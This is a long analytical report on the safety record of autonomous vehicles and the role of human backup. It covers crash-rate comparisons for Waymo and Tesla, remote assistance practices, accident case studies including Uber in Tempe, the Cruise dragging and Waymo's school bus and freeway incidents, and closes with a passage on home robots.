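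Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same zip codes and also found substantial reductions. People make liability claims against the party they blame, so claims indicate fault better than a count of every crash does, but they are harder for independent researchers to obtain.

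The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published its own count in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers collected the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA on highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, which left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one without expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

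Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, even though Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for unreported human crashes or give extra weight to dangerous districts.

The agreement is weaker in individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human one, though this was based on just two crashes. The San Francisco benchmarks also differ. Waymo puts human injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Unreported crashes explain a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo's figure reflects the busy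 districts where its taxis work, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. If we use the lower figure and add unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is about 64 percent instead of 90.

Injuries fell partly because many driverless cars were empty. Of the 64 Waymos in these crashes, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Across all companies, someone was injured in 66 percent of the more serious crashes involving human drivers but only 28 percent of those involving driverless cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44 percent. Jang therefore estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap, though they do not explain why driverless cars crash less often.

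Jang mainly examines what kinds of crash automated cars have. This requires no mileage figures, so Jang could include companies that don't publish any. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was also much smaller. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

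A smaller share does not prove a lower rate, because other crashes may have become more common. Still, these results fit the lower rates that Waymo and IIHS found for the same kinds of crash. Jang used a language model to classify accounts that the companies had written themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the written accounts. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact records, but the result for turning crashes still depends largely on the model's classifications.

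This evidence doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can do better than average and still drive worse than a careful person.

### What remote helpers do

Waymo's cars drive without constant human supervision. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate program checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Software is better suited to this constant checking than people, whose attention fades.

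The remaining human backup is remote assistance. A car sends a request for help to a pool of staff, and whoever is free answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car then follows the suggestion, waits before following it or rejects it. In one example from Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Seven companies sent letters in response to Markey's inquiry in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's staff also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. Waymo's cars sometimes request help when they could confidently continue without it, and usually resolve the question before anyone answers. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines.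 A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

The table combines the letters with figures from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the helper.

| Company | Typical one-way delay, in milliseconds | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | No |
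| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad | No, apart from an emergency tool limited to 2 mph |
| Zoox | Not given, but 333 at worst | No |

Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car is in danger, and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 7 feet in 150 milliseconds and 11 feet in 250. Nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote advice. Waymo replies that helpers have no part in avoiding collisions, and that the car checks their advice against current conditions before using it. A helper also takes seconds to look at the scene and respond, much longer than the signal takes to arrive. Waymo's argument about the delay is convincing.

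A car can reject a helper's suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But if it asks for help because it cannot interpret a scene, it may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. In one case, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information. Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas helpers need only a local driving licence, so they may never have passed a test on US road rules. Waymo says it trains them on those rules.

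Tesla gives its remote staff more power than Waymo does. According to Tesla's letter, they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems or change its path. If nothing else works, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's closest equivalent only lets staff move a stopped car slowly from a fast road onto the shoulder, and as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

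Remote driving has also caused crashes. In the critical newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) found five NHTSA reports of crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. The low speed limit should keep such crashes minor, but in these cases the human backup caused a collision when the car had only been delayed. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

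### Whether a car with remote helpers is self-driving

Brooks argues that robotaxis that rely on people elsewhere are not the self-driving cars the industry promised. Waymo says in its letter that it does not use remote drivers and that its software handles "all real-time driving tasks and decision-making." Markey's office takes a similar view to Brooks, arguing that if helpers intervene often, the cars still depend heavily on people, even if nobody touches the controls.

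Waymo and Brooks disagree partly because they mean different things by the word. Waymo means that the software does the driving. The evidence for this includes a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which checked whether Waymo's helpers were giving advice or driving. Brooks means that the service should be able to run without people standing by, and none of the seven companies has shown that its service can.

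All seven companies refused to say how often helpers step in, so it is still unknown how much the cars depend on people. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret. It also says that requests per mile have fallen considerably, and that the raw number means little because the cars resolve most requests before a helper replies. May Mobility argues that companies measure help sessions too differently for a fair comparison.

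These objections don't justify withholding everything. Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude requests that had no effect on it. No company gave that figure either. Motional came closest to describing a trend, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. The software has evidently improved at getting around obstacles, but those percentages don't show whether helpers are less busy overall.

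### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed on city streets and highways. It is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that drivers of such cars are prone to the same inattention and misplaced trust seen in the laboratory experiments.

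NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 reports from Tesla for July 2026, the most for any month and up from 135 in March. They cover both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older system. Four of the crashes killed seven people in total. In one, according to Maryland police, a Tesla turning left failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. Jang found that turning crashes were relatively rare among driverless cars, but this Tesla had a driver at the wheel. Tesla withheld its written account, so the public cannot tell whether the driver tried to intervene.

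The count could be rising without the software getting worse, because more cars may be using it, and for longer distances. Under the 30-second rule, the count also includes crashes that happened after a driver had switched the system off. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven with the system on, broken down by type of road.

Tesla publishes mileage for FSD and says that cars using it have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to the newsletter Motorhead. Motorhead counters that Tesla's own figures now show fewer miles between crashes. But the share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report. City streets are harder to drive, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the system had improved on every kind of road. Motorhead also reports that crashes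 with airbag deployments more than doubled on both city streets and highways in the first nine months of 2026, but we can't judge the software from this increase without knowing how much FSD mileage grew on each.

A fair comparison between FSD and Waymo would be difficult even with perfect mileage data. Waymo's record measures what the machine does when no driver can correct it, while Tesla's FSD record measures the machine and driver together, so crashes that the driver prevented don't appear in it. Drivers can also switch FSD off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, in which case the hardest miles count towards the human record instead. A low crash rate with FSD on might mean that the software is excellent, that drivers catch its errors, or that they use it mainly in easy conditions.

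Test cars from robotaxi companies come closer to allowing a comparison, because the same companies have run cars with and without a safety driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers in San Francisco. But companies may use safety drivers for newer software or harder streets, so comparing cars with and without one can't isolate the safety driver's effect. The IIHS data include 25 police-reportable crashes in Waymo's supervised cars, but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

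### Tesla's robotaxis before and after the safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD. They started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat, and Tesla began gradually removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In June 2026, Electrek reported that 31 Tesla robotaxis had been active in the past week, only 14 of them unsupervised. The others had a safety monitor or, in the San Francisco Bay Area, a human driver. By October 2026, NHTSA estimated that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The estimate appears in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a notice about a petition that the agency is still assessing.

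The fleet now includes the Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on September 3. It has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a monitor inside could not take over in the usual way. Tesla still cannot offer paid driverless rides in California.

By mid-January, while the monitors were still on board, the robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about once every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). By Tesla's own figure, human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' rate four times as high. By NHTSA's figure, human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles, which would make it almost nine times as high.

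Neither ratio is reliable. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) explains that the NHTSA figure covers only crashes reported to the police, while the robotaxi count includes minor ones. When EVXL includes unreported minor crashes, it puts the human average at about one crash every 200,000 miles, which makes the robotaxi rate about 3.5 times the human rate. The IIHS found that only 22 percent of reported crashes were serious enough for the police. If the same share applies to Tesla, its robotaxis had about three such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles, roughly twice the police-reported human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22 percent, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025. The robotaxis probably crashed more often than human drivers, but the data can't show by how much.

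A comparison of Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors avoids some of these problems, because the reporting rules are the same. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles through September 2026, or about one every 83,000 miles. That rate is lower than the rate with monitors, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Tesla also had time to improve the software, and may have removed monitors first on the routes where the cars did best. Still, the figures give no sign that removing the monitors made crashes more frequent.

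The trend in the driverless cars is less encouraging. Motorhead counts three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, though the fleet was also growing. One of these crashes put someone in hospital. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Early counts can be wrong. EVWire reported that Tesla had no robotaxi crashes in June, but Motorhead's later count includes three.

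### The "false summit" argument

In its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo argued that a company cannot reach full autonomy just by improving a driver-assistance system. It called this route a "false summit", a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* presents the argument as a criticism of Tesla, though Waymo's list does not name the company.

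Waymo argues that developers may fail to improve a system when people compensate for its faults, because this hides the faults. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards a cyclist and the driver nudges the wheel. The engineers may record a small correction, but they never learn whether the car would have recovered, stopped or hit the cyclist. Without a driver, the system has to deal with the consequences of its own decision, and the engineers can see the result. Brooks made a similar observation about people smoothing over a machine's mistakes, but he used it to explain why weak systems seem to work.

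This argument favours Waymo, the company making it, which has by far the most driverless miles. But Waymo also relies on supervised driving. It announced that in July 2026 it began testing its system in a new Hyundai model with a specialist on board, before letting the car drive alone. Its position must therefore be that supervised miles are not enough, which is much easier to defend than the claim that nothing can be learned from them.

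Tesla's best answer is that it has already moved from supervised to driverless service. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, as saying that the service had grown at a high compounding weekly rate. By then it had expanded from Austin to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla's claim of no notable incidents evidently excludes minor collisions, since Motorhead's count includes driverless crashes from May onwards. A supporter could add that customers' cars encounter rare situations far more often than a small test fleet would, and that each driver takeover shows engineers where to look for a fault. This is an advantage if the driver notices the fault and Tesla can tell necessary takeovers from needless ones.

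Tesla has shown that a driver-assistance system can develop into a working driverless taxi, at least in some cities, but not that the taxi is as safe as a human driver, let alone as safe as Waymo. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Tesla would need about 18 million driverless miles without such a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse. By September it had driven nearly two million. Waymo's fleet covers 18 million miles in less than five weeks.

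## Accident investigations: what happened when the backup was needed

Accident investigators can often use sensor logs and video to reconstruct what the human backup did while a machine was failing, which a crash rate averaged over millions of miles can't show. But their evidence is skewed toward failures, because when a safety driver brakes in time or a remote helper gives good advice, there is usually no crash to investigate. Case reports can therefore explain how a backup fails, but not how often it fails or how many accidents it prevents.

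The human backup failed at a different point in each of the five cases below. The person was looking away, had no time to act, had too many requests, gave a wrong answer, or never received a request.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with only a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The table summarises the NTSB's timeline of the crash.

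| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes the label to "unknown" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It changes the label back to "bicycle", finds that it can't steer around her, and starts a one-second hold on emergency action |
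| 0.2 | The hold ends, the car begins to slow down and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to handle pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber deliberately added the one-second hold because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. It relied on the safety driver to deal with any real emergency in the meantime.

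Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that braking turned on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Vasquez had enough time to prevent the crash. In 5.6 seconds at 44 miles per hour, a car covers about 360 feet. A driver who saw Herzberg when the radar detected her, took 2.72 seconds to respond, the average in the simulator studies, and then braked hard would have stopped in about 270 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Vasquez was looking down while a television show streamed on a phone, and looked up only about a second before impact.

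Vasquez was distracted, and Uber had made that more likely. In late 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did. The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency.

The monitoring formula assumes that the machine's error rate is fixed, but Uber made its machine less safe because a person was there to correct it. If the Volvo's automatic braking would prevent 17 out of 20 crashes like this one, a safety driver who replaces it has to prevent more than 85 percent of them to make the car safer. Few people in the monitoring experiments did that well.

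### Elish's moral crumple zone

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a person in this position absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This person is usually the nearest operator, who had limited control over what the system did. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel led operators to believe a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

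The operators at Three Mile Island were misreading a misleading instrument, but Vasquez, Uber's driver, had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and several seconds to use it. Someone who watches a phone while responsible for a moving car deserves some blame. But decades of vigilance research had shown that people who monitor a reliable machine stop paying attention, and Uber chose to depend on one person's attention. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's part. Uber controlled the changes most likely to prevent another such death, and it went back to two people per car and removed the one-second hold.

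Blame also affects which systems companies deploy. A company loses less from an error when it can blame the operator, even though the victim is harmed just as much. If the company counts only its own losses, it may therefore be more willing to deploy a dangerous system that has a human backup, even if the backup doesn't make the system safer.

### Cruise and the pullover that did harm

Shortly before 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

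Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to NHTSA the following month. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which made the car try to pull out of traffic. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a car that stays in its lane after a minor bump blocks the road and may be hit from behind. But this time a person was trapped underneath, and the car should have stayed where it was.

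Human backup could have done little about the first impact, which came moments after the other car hit the pedestrian, but it might have prevented the dragging. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash as part of an investigation Cruise commissioned, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. A remote helper who saw the video could have made the same decision, but the car drove on without waiting for one.

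The lack of time was therefore partly a result of the design. A car that has already stopped can stay still until someone has looked at the scene. To fix this, Cruise changed 950 cars so that they would stay still after more kinds of crash.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash causing serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without such a crash to show that it happens less than once every 10 million miles. The strangest situations come up too rarely in ordinary driving to test how a fallback behaves in them, so developers have to stage them on a test track or in simulation.

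The public nearly didn't learn about the dragging. Cruise's early accounts to regulators focused on the first impact, and in November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Without the video, the incident would have been recorded as a crash that a human driver caused and a robotaxi could not avoid, and the failure of the fallback would have been missed.

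### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut of December 20, 2025 began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected about 130,000 customers. Waymo's cars had time to wait for human help, but their requests to confirm dark traffic signals overwhelmed the people answering them.

Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution in the early days of its service. The checks were little burden with a small fleet, but they also added little safety, since the cars already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop and a helper would usually confirm this. In the deferral formula, p − q was close to zero, so the checks stopped being worthwhile as soon as a queue raised h. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively on their own. Adding helpers would have shortened the queue but left many unnecessary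 checks in place.

The blackout also shows that the harm an error does depends on how many machines make it at once. One taxi that stops at a junction for three minutes as a safe fallback is a nuisance, but if taxis do this across a city during an emergency, they can hold up fire engines.

San Francisco had more trouble on July 4, 2026, when disabled Waymos probably contributed to severe congestion, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for rules on robotaxis during large events and emergencies. Local congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require companies to communicate better with first responders.

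Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, a rare example of a company publishing successes alongside a failure. Waymo's account doesn't include how many cars got stuck or how many crossings involved a helper, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus.

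The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

The machine stopped, detected a possible school bus and referred the question to a person, as a good deferral system should. Five human drivers broke the law at the same spot. The person consulted then turned the machine's correct action into a wrong one. This amounts to a false override, although that person only answered a question.

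The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the helper had a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe guidance. The helper was not one of Waymo's overseas staff. The connection is unlikely to be the cause, because both vehicles were standing still and a delay of a fraction of a second would have changed nothing. The third question is the most important. If investigators blame only the helper, that person will be in Elish's moral crumple zone, with less control than Vasquez had and a much narrower view of the road.

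The car should have needed much stronger evidence before it moved. Suppose that waiting for the bus to leave costs $1, and that passing a bus while children are boarding does $1,000 of expected harm, because there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death valued at $10 million. The car should then go only if the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1 in 1,000. If the car put that chance at 50 percent before asking, a "No" would justify going only if helpers missed fewer than about one in 1,000 loading buses. If the car was already 99 percent sure the bus was loading, they would have to miss fewer than about one in 100,000. People answering quick questions over a video link are unlikely to be that reliable, so a single "No" should rarely be enough to overrule the car's own suspicion.

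The January case was one of many. NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025, after a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove round the front of it and past its stop arm while students were getting off. The Austin school district documented 19 cases during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The district had asked Waymo not to operate during the hours when children were boarding and leaving buses, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would comply. Such a pause would shrink the operating domain for a few hours a day, and neither the software nor the helper would need to recognise a school bus during that time.

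Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had finished installing a fix by November 17. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its inquiry happened after that date, so on November 6, 2026, it opened a second inquiry into whether the fix works. That inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and was still open at the start of December. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began.

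NHTSA will have to separate two kinds of failure. In some cases, the software may still be setting the car in motion without human help. In the January case, the car moved only after the helper answered its question. Better software for recognising buses would have helped there only if it had made the question unnecessary or allowed the car to reject the answer.

These incidents also show that we can learn little about a backup's quality from a list of its failures. Suppose 20 cars passed stopped school buses because helpers gave wrong answers. The helpers would have been right 99.8 percent of the time if they had answered 10,000 questions about school buses, but only 80 percent of the time if they had answered 100. Since the companies won't say how often helpers step in, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. The bus cameras also record human offenders, so a school district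 could compare the share of Waymos that pass a stopped bus with the share of human drivers who do.

### Waymo in freeway work zones

In the fifth case, people could have helped if the cars had requested help in time. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, covers the history up to the summer. In Phoenix, one Waymo on April 11, 2026, and five more on April 19 drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational fixes. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

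These are the 13 known entries, though the recall report also mentions "other events". Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In both cases, nothing would have prompted the car to ask for help, and the recall report doesn't mention any such request.

At least one of the cars in May had people inside. Barmann quotes a passenger who said the Waymo "blasted through cones" and swerved near large trucks while sirens sounded, and who felt "utterly helpless." The passenger could see the mistake immediately, but a backup must also be able to act, and someone in the back of a robotaxi has no brake pedal.

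Waymo stopped all driverless freeway trips on May 19 and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that had the affected system and could use freeways without a driver. It was the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made its helpers better able to assist a car that had already entered a zone. Slowing down gives the software and the helper more time, but these last two measures work only if the car, or someone monitoring it, suspects something is wrong.

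By June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that the public service came back only on July 29, first in Phoenix. The cars had probably spent the month before that driving on freeways without paying customers. The company said the service would return everywhere, "including areas with construction," according to Gizmodo.

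The next known entry came a little over three months later, on November 5, when three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* gives slightly later dates for both incidents. The officer acted as the human backup, much as Brooks had on the steep street in San Francisco, but at far greater risk.

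On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order became public on November 17 through reports such as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the earlier restrictions and fixes. To get the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has given no timetable, and as of early December there was no report that it had lifted the order.

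Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, although the DMV has no authority there. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Trips on ordinary streets continue.

Waymo points out that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, and calls the episodes largely isolated. Its crash record is very good, but its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the record is weak evidence about this problem. The DMV was right not to wait for an injury. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 95 feet every second, and road workers on foot have no protection from it. The workers, unlike the passengers, had also not agreed to take part.

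It is hard to say whether the recall made any difference. There were 13 known entries in about six months of public freeway service before the pause and three in just over three months after it. But the cars all run the same software, so several may make the same mistake in the same place. The entries happened on three days before the pause and one day after it, which is consistent with a large improvement or with none. Calculating a rate would also require the freeway mileage.

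After the first car enters a closed lane, a person who notices can close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet, because the cars share software. A company wouldn't have this option with human drivers. The person only needs to act before the next car arrives, rather than within seconds. The recall report doesn't include how far apart the seven entries in May were, so it's unclear whether a closure could have prevented some of them.

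### Remedies that conflict

A comparison of the five cases shows why companies can't fix human backup simply by adding more of it.

| Case | Time available to a person | Did the system ask for help? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | About five seconds | Only an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Attention |
| Cruise, 2023 | Almost none before the impact, and none before the pullover because the car didn't wait | Not before it moved | Time |
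| Blackout, 2025 | Minutes | Yes, too often | Helper capacity |
| School bus, 2026 | As long as the bus stood there | Yes | The answer |
| Freeway work zones, 2026 | Seconds before entry, perhaps longer before the next car | No request reported | Detection of the problem |

More helpers would have made a clear difference only in the blackout. Cameras that check whether a driver is watching the road might have saved Herzberg, but they are no use in a car without a driver. Better training might have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, although requiring the car to wait whenever it suspects a school bus would be more reliable.

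Some remedies for one failure make another more likely. Waymo could set its cars to ask for help at the slightest sign of roadworks, which might stop some of them from entering closed lanes. But cones are common, and a large increase in requests could cause queues like those during the blackout. Helpers under pressure to clear a queue would also have less time to look at each scene and might give more wrong answers. Waymo should therefore add requests only where a mistake could kill someone and a person can see something the car has missed. When cars asked for confirmation at dark signals, helpers mostly could not see anything the car had missed.

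Whether a car should stop depends on the situation. Cruise's car should have stayed still after the impact, and the Waymo in Austin should have stayed still until the bus pulled in its stop arms. During the blackout, however, stationary cars were the problem. On a freeway, a car that stops in a moving lane to wait for advice may cause a crash, so on-call help is much less useful there than on city streets, even when the car detects that it needs help.

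Waymo has gone back to an older arrangement on freeways, where, Potter reports, it continues to test with trained specialists behind the wheel. These drivers can see a line of cones and brake at once, without waiting for the car to request help. But they have the same job Vasquez had, so their value depends on how long Waymo keeps them at the wheel without a break, whether anyone checks that they are watching, and whether the car's own emergency braking stays on.

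## Home robots, from vacuum cleaners to humanoids

Robot vacuum cleaners can take a wrong turn in a living room without endangering anyone, so companies could sell them long before engineers had solved navigation. The early Roombas had no map and drove until they bumped into something, then turned and set off again. According to Brooks, iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots in homes by July 2026.

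The robot vacuum's small size and low speed made up for its lack of intelligence. A typical one weighs about 4 kilograms and moves at about 0.3 metres per second, so bumping into someone's shin does little harm. It can also clean the same floor repeatedly. If each run misses a random fifth of the floor, three runs leave less than 1 percent untouched. More runs won't clean a patch behind a closed door, but the owner can open the door. If the robot jams under a sofa, it can switch off its motors and wait safely until someone lifts it out with one hand.

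These rescues take some of the owner's time. A commenter on one of Brooks's essays had a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, that needed help almost every week. Weekly help is tolerable for a machine that cleans every day, but less so for one that does a single weekly chore.

### Small robots that do serious harm

Stairs make an error more serious, even for a robot vacuum cleaner. A 4-kilogram machine that falls 2.6 metres releases about 100 joules, more than 500 times its kinetic energy while cleaning. Makers fit sensors underneath that detect the edge of a step, so the owner doesn't have to watch.

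A light, slow robot can still start a fire. Its lithium battery can overheat, and a robot that returns to its dock by itself may be charging when nobody is home to intervene. The battery and charger therefore need automatic cut-offs.

A home robot's camera can cause harm even when the robot works as intended. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (2022), Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review traced private images that had reached social media groups. Development versions of a Roomba had taken the pictures in 2020, and iRobot had sent them to a contractor whose workers labelled objects to train the software. Some of those workers shared the images. iRobot replied that the robots were modified test machines, not products on sale, and that the people using them had agreed in writing to send it data. This kind of harm is harder to repair than a missed patch of floor, because nobody can reliably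 recall a photograph that strangers have copied.

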